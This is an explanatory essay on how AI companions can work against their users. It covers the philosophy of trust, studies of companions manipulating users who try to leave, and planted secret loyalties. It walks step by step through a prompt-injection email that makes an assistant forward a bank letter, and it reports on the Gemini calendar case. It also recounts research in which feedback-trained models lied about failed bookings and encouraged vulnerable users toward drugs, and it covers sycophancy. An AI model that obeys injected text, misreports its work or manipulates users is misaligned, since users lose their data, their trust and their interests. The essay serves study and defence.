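# AI companions that betray their users: grounds for suspicion and ways to verify

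## What would count as betrayal by an AI companion?

An AI companion is an AI system that maintains a personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner, confidant or personal assistant. Users confide in companions, ask them for advice and increasingly let companions act for them. A companion can therefore harm the person it appears to serve. People call it betrayal when a friend or spouse does this, but philosophers disagree about whether the word applies to a machine. Their disagreement affects what to look for when a companion's behaviour seems wrong.

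In late 2026, AI companions range from apps such as Replika, which offer friendship or romance, to personal agents that run errands through a user's inbox, calendar or payment account. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fall somewhere between, since many people turn to them for comfort although their makers did not design them for it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "companion" to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, and adds that the system only has to seem caring to the human.

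Data on how many people use AI companions are patchy. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on media, that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025. The estimate covers only one country and one age group, and teenagers who chat with a companion a few times a month may not confide in it.

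An AI companion appears to the user as a single character, but it has several parts. The model is the trained neural network that produces the companion's words and actions. The provider is the company that runs the companion and decides its model, instructions and updates. The provider writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages and that the user usually cannot see. Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Google added memory to their chatbots to tailor replies to each user. Tools are connections that let the model do more than talk, such as read mail or make a payment.

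On each turn, the companion's software combines the system prompt, some notes from memory, the recent conversation and anything its tools have fetched into one long text, which the model continues. If the continuation calls for a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The user sees the final reply. A new model, an edited line in the system prompt, a wrong note in memory or a sentence in somebody else's email fetched by a tool can all change that reply. So a user may be right that the companion has turned against her but not know which part is responsible.

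### Reliance, trust and betrayal

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to the moral philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier argues that we rely on people when we count on how they will behave, whether out of habit, fear or self-interest, and trust them when we count on their good will towards us. She writes that "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

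The two attitudes often mix. Baier's customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't interfere with his profits. The provider of a companion is in much the same position.

She also describes trust as having three parts: A trusts B with some valued thing C. For a companion, C might be a secret, a bank account or the user's opinion of her family. The companion should stay within the limits of what the user has entrusted to it, and good will does not excuse exceeding them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, even if he meant well. Similarly, someone who tells a friend her troubles has entrusted the friend with "knowledge of my affairs, not their management".

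Later philosophers tended to drop Baier's middle term, being let down, and to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* restores the distinction with the example of a journal editor. An author who promises the editor a paper and never writes it has let the editor down, but one who writes it and sends it to a rival journal has betrayed him, because their joint enterprise called for loyalty, a preferential commitment to one party over others. For an AI companion, loyalty can mean just acting in the user's interests, including when the user is not watching or could be exploited.

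Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that a machine can be unreliable but not disloyal in this sense. He sorts theories of trust into three kinds. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one expects. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, because it ignores motives. The affective account, which he traces to Baier among others, requires the trusted party to be moved by good will and by the thought that someone is counting on them. An AI system can act as if it were moved in this way, but nothing matters to it. The normative account requires a party that can answer for its conduct and take the blame, which Ryan thinks a machine cannot do.

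Ryan borrows a thought experiment from another philosopher, Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although the passenger's wife needs to reach a hospital. Both men conclude that the robot has disappointed the passenger but not betrayed him, because it could not have done otherwise. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the companies that make it. He restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a companion that will discuss anything does not fit that description well. But the point about feeling does not depend on how many tasks a system can do, so a companion's wider range does not by itself show that it can betray someone.

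Some replies to this kind of objection defend the word "trust". *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) finds two unwarranted assumptions behind the objection, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between persons and the other about whether people mean the word literally. It argues that giving up either assumption is enough to answer the objection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts a broader sense of trust than the philosophers', partly because everyday speech already has one. Neither reply explains what a machine would have to do to betray somebody.

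John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) tries to explain how a robot could betray its user. It centers on hidden state deception, in which a robot gives a signal that conceals a capacity or state it really has. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from the user while a concealed camera keeps recording. When such deception works against the user, Danaher counts it as betrayal because of the kind of relation it damages. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, he separates thin relations, such as a purchase, from thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal undoes a thick relation, typically for the sake of a third party. Companies market companions for thick roles, so they cannot disclaim these duties on the ground that the friend is a device. Nor can the maker claim the robot's loyalty for itself, since the shared history is with the user. Danaher's test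 is to ask whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man courts a woman with another man's words.

Danaher's argument is weakest in its premise that a robot can be enough of a friend to betray someone. He holds that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of inner states, in humans as in robots, so a robot that behaves consistently and completely as a friend may count as one for ethical purposes. Readers who agree with the sociologist Sherry Turkle that simulated feeling is never feeling will reject this, and he concedes that without the premise the special harm of robot betrayal becomes hard to explain. His fallback is that the law already imposes duties of loyalty on lawyers and trustees, whether or not they are anyone's friends, and could extend such duties to robots or to the companies behind them.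 Such duties seem the better model for an agent with access to a bank account, even if the premise holds.

Ryan and Danaher disagree about whether a machine can commit betrayal, but both allow that the user can be wronged. An investigation into a companion's conduct can leave this dispute open. As a working definition, a companion betrays its user when it acts against interests the user has entrusted to it while appearing to serve them. This definition refers to conduct and appearances, so it requires neither an inner life nor an intention to deceive. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) start from the person deceived and argue that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it. The word "against" excludes plain mistakes, in which the companion lets the user down but its conduct still follows the user's interests and better information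 would correct it.

A hidden goal is an aim that steers a companion's behaviour but that the companion does not disclose, whether someone put it there or training produced it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, would class this use of "aim" as an "as-if" description. It describes what the system's actions tend towards and leaves open whether the system intends anything.

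### One piece of advice, five explanations

In an invented case, Ines has talked to her companion most evenings for eight months, and it can read her mail. One night she complains that her old friend Paul has cancelled dinner again. The companion replies that Paul has taken her for granted for years and that she would be happier without him. She stops answering his messages and loses a good friend. At least five different causes could have produced the companion's reply.

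1. It was a plain error. Ines has a colleague with the same first name, and the memory feature filed a nasty quarrel with the colleague under her friend.
2. The advice serves the provider's interest. The company tuned the companion to lengthen conversations, and people with fewer friends have longer ones.
3. An outsider has taken over. A fraudster who is after Ines's savings, and who knows that Paul would warn her, sent an email with concealed instructions for any AI system that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
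4. The model learned a habit by accident. Its training text was full of forum threads in which strangers answer every complaint about a friend with "drop him", and nobody at the company noticed.
5. The machine has a goal of its own. Training left the model with a tendency to keep itself in use, which nobody chose, and Paul has been urging Ines to switch to another product.

Correcting the facts shows whether the companion's advice was a plain error. If Ines deletes the incorrect note and the companion now defends Paul, the note alone explains its earlier advice. Across many users, errors of this sort should also lead to advice to keep a bad friend about as often as advice to drop a good one, whereas each of the other four histories would bias the advice in a particular direction.

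A takeover leaves evidence that an investigator can find. If the investigator removes the fraudster's email from what the model reads, the advice should stop. Other users, who never received the email, will have seen nothing unusual. But if the companion had already copied the instructions into its memory, the advice would continue after the email was deleted, and the case would at first look like one of the others.

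It is harder to tell whether the advice serves the provider's interest or is an accidental habit, because both can come out of training and both would show up for thousands of users who have never heard of Paul. It helps to ask who gains. If the advice follows the provider's income, the companion should criticise the friend who takes up Ines's evenings and spare the friend who uses the same app. If it picked up a habit from advice forums, it would criticise both, and probably her sister too. Documents are better evidence than conversations here, especially the system prompt and the measure the provider used to tune the model. Knox and colleagues list misaligned optimisation objectives and commercial incentives as separate causes of harmful traits in companions, and they name XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as one that its makers explicitly optimised for engagement. An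 accidental habit can also become the provider's choice, if the provider discovers it, sees that it raises usage and leaves it alone.

If the companion had a goal of its own, it should change how it pursues that goal as circumstances change. Once Paul stopped recommending the rival product, the companion would have no more reason to disparage him. If an advertisement for that product then reached Ines's inbox, the companion might fail to mention it. A fixed habit of condemning friends would not adapt like this. The companion might also stop pursuing its goal whenever the text in front of the model suggested that someone was checking. Establishing such a goal would take many observations, far more than Ines could make in one evening's conversation. An investigator would also first have to rule out a line in the system prompt telling the model to retain users at any cost, which could produce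 the same pattern.

Krueger and Osler recount a real case similar to hers. In early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon added guardrails and severely limited what the chatbot could do. This is weak evidence against explaining the advice by the provider's interest, since a company might also withdraw a profitable feature once it became embarrassing. The advice alone does not show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

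HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), chats amiably with its crew and then kills all but one of them. Arthur C. Clarke's sequel, the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), attributes the killings to a conflict between HAL's instructions, although a viewer who knows only the film could easily conclude that HAL had developed a goal of its own. Officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who were awake, which conflicted with its basic task of reporting information without distortion. Nobody ordered the killings. But HAL hid the mission's purpose in obedience to people other than the crew, so by the working definition it was arguably betraying the astronauts before it killed anyone.

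## Who else might a companion be working for?

HAL took orders from officials whom the two astronauts could not question. A companion's user is in a milder version of that position, because other parties can influence what the companion says and does. The provider has a business to run. A stranger can slip instructions into something the companion reads, and someone with access to the training can give the model a secret preference. The public may also have a claim on the companion if a user talks about hurting somebody. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to protect the people they act for, points out that a loyal model must judge whose interests it represents and who may see which information.

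### The provider

The provider has the most direct influence and needs no trickery to use it. It writes the system prompt, decides what the training rewards, and sets commercial rules such as how many free messages a user gets each day. Many companion apps depend on subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which all bring in more money when people stay longer.

The best measurements of how this affects conversations come from the moment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all. In three sets of chat logs, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, rising to more than half among the most engaged users. An app can therefore use a goodbye as a sign that it is about to lose a user's attention.

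They then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. After four exchanges with the companion, the researchers sent a stock farewell and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. The abstract calls these 1,200 farewells real, although the user was simulated. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by tactic. Some companions said it was too early to go, hinted that the user would miss something or claimed to be hurt. Others pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or, in role-play, physically held the user back.

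The best-known result is that 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. This is the average for five apps. It falls to 31.2% when Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, is included, because Flourish produced no manipulative replies. Neither average is a good guide to a particular app, since the rates varied widely: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

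De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as support for their view that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. That may be right, but the other five apps fit the pattern less neatly. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising and sold extras, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five. Replika, which had no advertising, had more than twice Chai's rate. Some of the clinginess may also come from the characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a companion that begs may be playing a part that a stranger wrote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour results from optimising the model, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know about it.

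To find out whether the tactics work, they built a chatbot called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

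| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
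| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the number of messages sent after the hint. Time and words increased about 5 and 6 times. The starting point was close to zero, so the effect was only three or four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. That matters little to one person on one evening, but it could add up to a good deal of attention for a company whose users say goodbye millions of times.

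Participants' ratings of their own feelings linked the effect of the hint to curiosity. For all five manipulative replies, anger helped explain the extra messages and words, apparently because people wrote back to object. Enjoyment and guilt did not help explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just written that it was grabbing them by the arm.

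Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. So a companion does not need a long relationship to keep someone from leaving. But the participants were paid and had barely met Jessie. Guilt might well work on someone like Ines after eight months of evening conversations, and the experiments cannot rule that out.

Customers would probably punish apps for the needy and threatening replies, which made people want to quit. But the hint kept people longest without raising their intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that compared replies only by usage and cancellations would therefore keep the hint.

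*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Participants described companions that ended nearly every reply with a question, demanded repeated proof of love or accused them of being unfaithful. One woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. The quarrels made money for the provider, but with a daily limit on free messages, they would do so even if nobody had designed the companion to quarrel.

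In the most alarming case, a 21-year-old woman on Character.ai had a companion that insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but it frightened her so much that she is now scared to try such a relationship again. The companion was a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure from a book she did not know, and the model may simply have been portraying that character accurately. The provider seriously failed by allowing a character on its service to threaten suicide to a user, but the threat is weak evidence that the provider had tuned the companion to keep her from leaving.

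Sixteen interviews are enough to show that people have such experiences and what they are like. The experiences are not confined to one app, since the participants used more than a dozen services, including ChatGPT and Claude. But the interviews can't establish how common any of this is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and wrote to people who had posted about their relationships, and the participants chose which excerpts to share. The interviews are also poor evidence of motive. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto" their users, but they studied what users saw, not the system prompts or the training.

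Their study also shows why it is hard to count betrayals from the outside, since one user may want behaviour that another finds a violation. One man picked his app because it would make explicit images. A woman on another service complained that her companion turned every topic into sex and carried on after she objected. For the harmful cases, Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense.

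A provider can want other things from a user than her time. Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, describes people who trust an AI agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own, and sorts the resulting harms into four types. Ines could meet all of them:

- Covert advertising: the companion suggests a restaurant for her dinner with Paul because the restaurant has paid. Researchers have tested a version of this on shoppers with sponsored products.
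- Political propaganda: it gives her a slanted account of an election.
- Behavioural nudging: it steers her towards choices that suit the company, such as staying up to talk.
- Surveillance: it passes on what she says about her friends, her health or her money.

In several of these cases the provider would be selling its influence to someone else, such as an advertiser or a political party. Surveillance is the hardest case to notice in conversation, because a companion could give Ines kind and accurate advice every evening while a copy of everything she said went to a data broker.

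Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue more generally, in *Cruel companionship*, that these products promise intimacy while their structure rules out a truly reciprocal relationship that respects the user's autonomy. On this view, even a companion that never manipulated users who tried to leave would fail to provide the intimacy it was sold on. Calling this betrayal seems too strong, because a user may know that the relationship is one-sided and still want it. Earlier work by De Freitas and others also found that AI companions reduce loneliness.

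### An outsider with an email

An outsider can turn a companion against its user without access to the company. Prompt injection, the fraudster's method in Ines's case, works because the model receives her request and his email as parts of one text and may follow either. The model has to work out from the text itself which parts are instructions. Companies label instructions and fetched material separately and train their models to ignore commands in the fetched material. This helps, but the models learn only a tendency to ignore such commands, and attackers can look for wording that gets past it.

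Suppose that Ines lets her companion search her mail and send messages. A theft could go like this:

1. A fraudster sends her what looks like a newsletter. Far down, where she is unlikely to read, a paragraph asks any AI assistant to find her latest bank letter and forward it.
2. Ines never opens the newsletter. The next morning she asks her companion to summarise her new mail.
3. The software fetches the newsletter and adds it to the text in front of the model.
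4. The model takes the paragraph for part of its task and calls the search tool, then the tool that sends mail.
5. The software carries out both calls, since they look like any other request from the model.
6. Ines receives a correct summary of her mail in the usual friendly tone.

She has not been careless by ordinary standards. The theft depends on a combination that the programmer Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta": the agent can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the theft in this example. But an assistant that cannot read mail from strangers or cannot send anything is much less useful, so users and providers are tempted to allow all three.

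In January 2026 the security company Miggo published a case of this kind involving Gemini, Google's assistant. Its researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, which took effect only when the invited person asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then read the invitation, wrote a summary of the person's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave the person a harmless answer. In many workplace set-ups, the attacker could read the new event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. The demonstration shows that a widely used assistant was open to the attack, but not that criminals had used it.

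Fixing the flaw protects future users but does less for someone whose letter has already been sent. *Loyal Agents* treats a disclosure as a harm whatever the recipient does with the information, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

This is betrayal under the working definition, because the companion acted against an interest Ines had entrusted to it while appearing to summarise her mail. Some readers will feel that the fraudster robbed her and the companion was only his tool, and the definition does not settle who is to blame. Nobody at the company wanted her bank letter sent out, but the company did decide that a request for a summary could lead to an outgoing message without anyone asking her first.

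### A planted loyalty

A planted loyalty, which the research literature calls a secret loyalty, is a disposition deliberately trained into a model to secretly favour a particular person or organisation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Someone must have intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and the people who run, inspect and use the model must not have been told. The beneficiary could be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. Because the loyalty is part of the model itself, it is present wherever the model is used and can't be removed by deleting an email, as an injected instruction might be.

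Such loyalties can differ in what triggers them and in how much they leave to the model's judgement. A companion with a narrow loyalty might recommend a particular bank whenever a user mentions a mortgage and behave normally otherwise. One with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its master in every conversation and decide for itself which would help most. It might encourage one user to vote, discourage another from voting and get a third to talk about her job at a ministry.

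The secrecy matters as much as the favouritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as directives a company publishes in its model's specification. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to an overt loyalty, and users can discount a companion's recommendations if its provider announces that it will recommend the provider's own products. A provider that trains the same preference into the model and conceals it has itself planted a secret loyalty.

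Fairly few others could plant a loyalty in a companion, because doing so takes access to the model's training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, published in January 2026, lists a foreign power with advanced hackers, an employee of an AI company and an AI system with aims of its own. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, identifies company leaders and governments as the most worrying candidates. Senior people at an AI company can reach the training systems and get around the monitoring, while governments could place or recruit insiders. The motive in both cases would be power, since a model that does much of the work in an economy or an administration could quietly favour whoever had planted the loyalty.

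The essay also estimates that there are about 25 people whose interests would be worth testing for first, and 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. These are rough guesses. A planted loyalty must favour somebody, so an investigator can list suspects and test whether a model treats them differently from comparable people. An investigator can't draw up such a list for a goal that emerged by accident. The essay adds that a single planter is unlikely to have reached every company, so investigators could use models from different companies to check one another, at least while no company is far ahead of the rest.

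This research is mostly about armies, governments and laboratories, and someone able to corrupt a leading model would be unlikely to target a person like Ines first. But people also have relationships with the same general models that do other work. Chen and Hiniker's participants included people whose partners ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A loyalty planted in such a model for political reasons could also affect those relationships, where people say things they would not tell an office assistant.

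No case of a deliberately planted loyalty appears to be publicly known outside research. The closest example that Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues give is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If that is true, nobody planted the behavior on purpose, but its effect on a user asking about politics would have been much the same as that of a planted loyalty.

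The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a planted loyalty is meant to stay hidden. Researchers who planted narrow loyalties in small models found that auditors working only from inputs and outputs could not tell these models from ordinary ones. But nobody has shown that current methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when and how to help whoever it secretly serves. If a user suspects her companion of serving a foreign government, the company's interest in revenue is probably the first explanation to consider.

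### The public

Suppose Ines, furious with Paul, asks her companion how to get into his flat while he is asleep. If the companion refuses, it puts Paul's safety ahead of her wishes, and most people would want it to. Under the working definition, this is not betrayal, because a companion that openly refuses is not pretending to serve her. It is also unclear whether she ever entrusted the companion with an interest in getting into Paul's flat.

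The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes a similar distinction. Claude should tell users what it will not help with, even if it does not say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise. A companion that deliberately gave Ines poor legal advice because it disapproved of her lawsuit would be much closer to betrayal than one that declined to discuss the lawsuit.

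Even an open refusal can let a user down. Someone who confides in a companion every night and gets a stock refusal on an especially bad one may feel abandoned, with good reason if the refusal mainly protected the company from embarrassment. *Loyal Agents* describes loyalty as helpfulness within limits and says it should not be confused with refusal. By that standard, a companion that refuses everything difficult protects its provider without being especially loyal to its user.

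Reporting a user to the police is harder to judge, partly because the companion may not be the one who reports. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to human reviewers, who may refer the case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month it announced an exception for minors, saying it would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

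A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 called that threshold into question. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It considered telling the police at the time but decided not to, because it saw no imminent and credible threat. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria.

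The case for reporting is that no friend owes anyone silence about a planned killing. Therapists in many countries may or must break confidence when a patient threatens a particular person, and few people call this betrayal. On Baier's account of trust, what a user entrusts to a companion has limits, and her interest in secrecy does not plausibly extend to a plan to kill someone.

One objection to companions reporting users to the police is that they would make mistakes. People write crime novels with their companions, rehearse arguments and say savage things they do not mean. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate would send police to many harmless people. Users who fear being reported may also stop confiding, including some who would have decided against violence after a calm conversation. Governments also differ in what they call a threat, so a procedure for reporting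 murder plans could be used to report criticism of a ruler, which is the surveillance in Erickson's list.

Anthropic's constitution says it could in principle be right for its model, Claude, to alert outsiders to serious wrongdoing without authorisation, but that Claude should rule this out for now because its judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be harmful. This restriction on Claude does not stop a company from passing on a conversation.

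Whether reporting a user betrays her depends largely on what she was led to expect. A therapist usually explains the limits of confidentiality in the first session, but a companion's provider may put them in a policy that few people read, while the companion asks for more detail at the end of every reply. If the companion has also told her that everything she says will stay between them, it has encouraged her to confide in it by making a promise that its provider was never going to keep. Reporting a threat to Paul's life might still be right, but Ines could fairly say that the companion had deceived her.

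## Can a companion turn harmful without anyone intending it?

The provider, the fraudster and the person who plants a secret loyalty each want something from Ines's companion. But the companion can also come to work against her without anyone intending it, because training favours replies that score highly, and harmful replies sometimes do.

Once a model has learned to continue text, its makers usually adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes the model more likely to give highly rated replies. The ratings can come from paid workers, other models or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users' clicks appeal to companies because they are free, plentiful and show what customers like.

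A click records only how a user felt about a reply at that moment. Suppose Ines complains about Paul, and the model sometimes suggests that she ring him and sometimes tells her that she deserves better friends. If users in her mood reward the second reply more often, training on their clicks will make the model give it more often. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting Ines to lose a friend, and without the model having any opinion of Paul.

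### Training on thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model using those rated especially high or low as good and bad examples. They then had the new version talk to users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings where they expected trouble.

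| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, put the user off booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
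| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model gave almost no problematic replies, apart from some in the advice setting. It began giving harmful replies within a few rounds, and these then grew more extreme. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one more than three times as large, changed in the same way.

The booking assistant comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by betrayal. Its booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would eventually find out, but only after the thumbs-up had entered the training data. This fits the working definition of betrayal, although nobody intended the assistant to lie.

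Few people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly.

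Such a small group is enough because a model gets the most approval by treating that group differently. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up for sound advice and two give one for encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and giving everyone encouragement gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 100, so training pushes it to find a cue that separates them. The targeting appeared even when the notes contained no hint of gullibility, so the cue did not have to be such a hint. Without anyone intending it, training produces something much like a planted loyalty with a narrow trigger.

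Standard tests often missed the change. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. This is to be expected, because a general test rarely contains the cue that sets off the behaviour.

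Neither of two obvious remedies reliably prevented the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a company that relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped claiming false successes and began to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. That is harder to catch than a false claim of success because it sounds like friendly advice.

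When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. It sometimes described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers are cautious about reading intent into this, because the reasoning a model writes may not be what produces its answer.

No real people took part, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the result needs only a few users who reward the wrong thing. That seems right, and the experiment is good evidence of what training does with such ratings, but it doesn't show how often real people give them. The models were also small, even for 2024.

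### Flattery in deployed systems

A milder case affected real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, on the 25th. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had noticed a problem by Sunday the 27th, changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

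OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements that would let outsiders check how much the thumbs data contributed.

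OpenAI's account of its testing is more damning than its account of the cause. The update did well in automated tests and got good feedback from the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. The company had therefore wrongly relied on user approval twice, first in training the model and then in deciding to release it. Nobody seems to have wanted a model that fuels people's anger, but OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

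Withdrawing one update did not get rid of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, for approval of what users do, which is harder to spot than agreement with a false fact. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a third set, describing lying, lawbreaking and other harmful conduct, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

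News reports usually repeat the study's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans. The figure seems to be an average of percentage-point differences across the three sets of prompts. It can't be a ratio for the Reddit posts, because the way the researchers chose them made the human rate zero.

Cheng and colleagues then measured how such approval affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In a third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those whose model took their side were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were about twice as large. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were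 13% more inclined to return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not noticeably weaken its influence.

The study compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may be because criticism from a machine made people more or less stubborn. Participants also answered questions right after a single conversation, and nobody checked later whether friendships ended. Still, a companion that takes its user's side every evening for eight months has many more chances to influence her than one that does so for eight turns.

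In Ines's case, sycophancy explains the advice about Paul more simply than most alternatives. She arrived angry with him and the companion agreed with her. If she came back the next evening missing him, a sycophantic companion would probably agree with that too, while one set on separating them would not.

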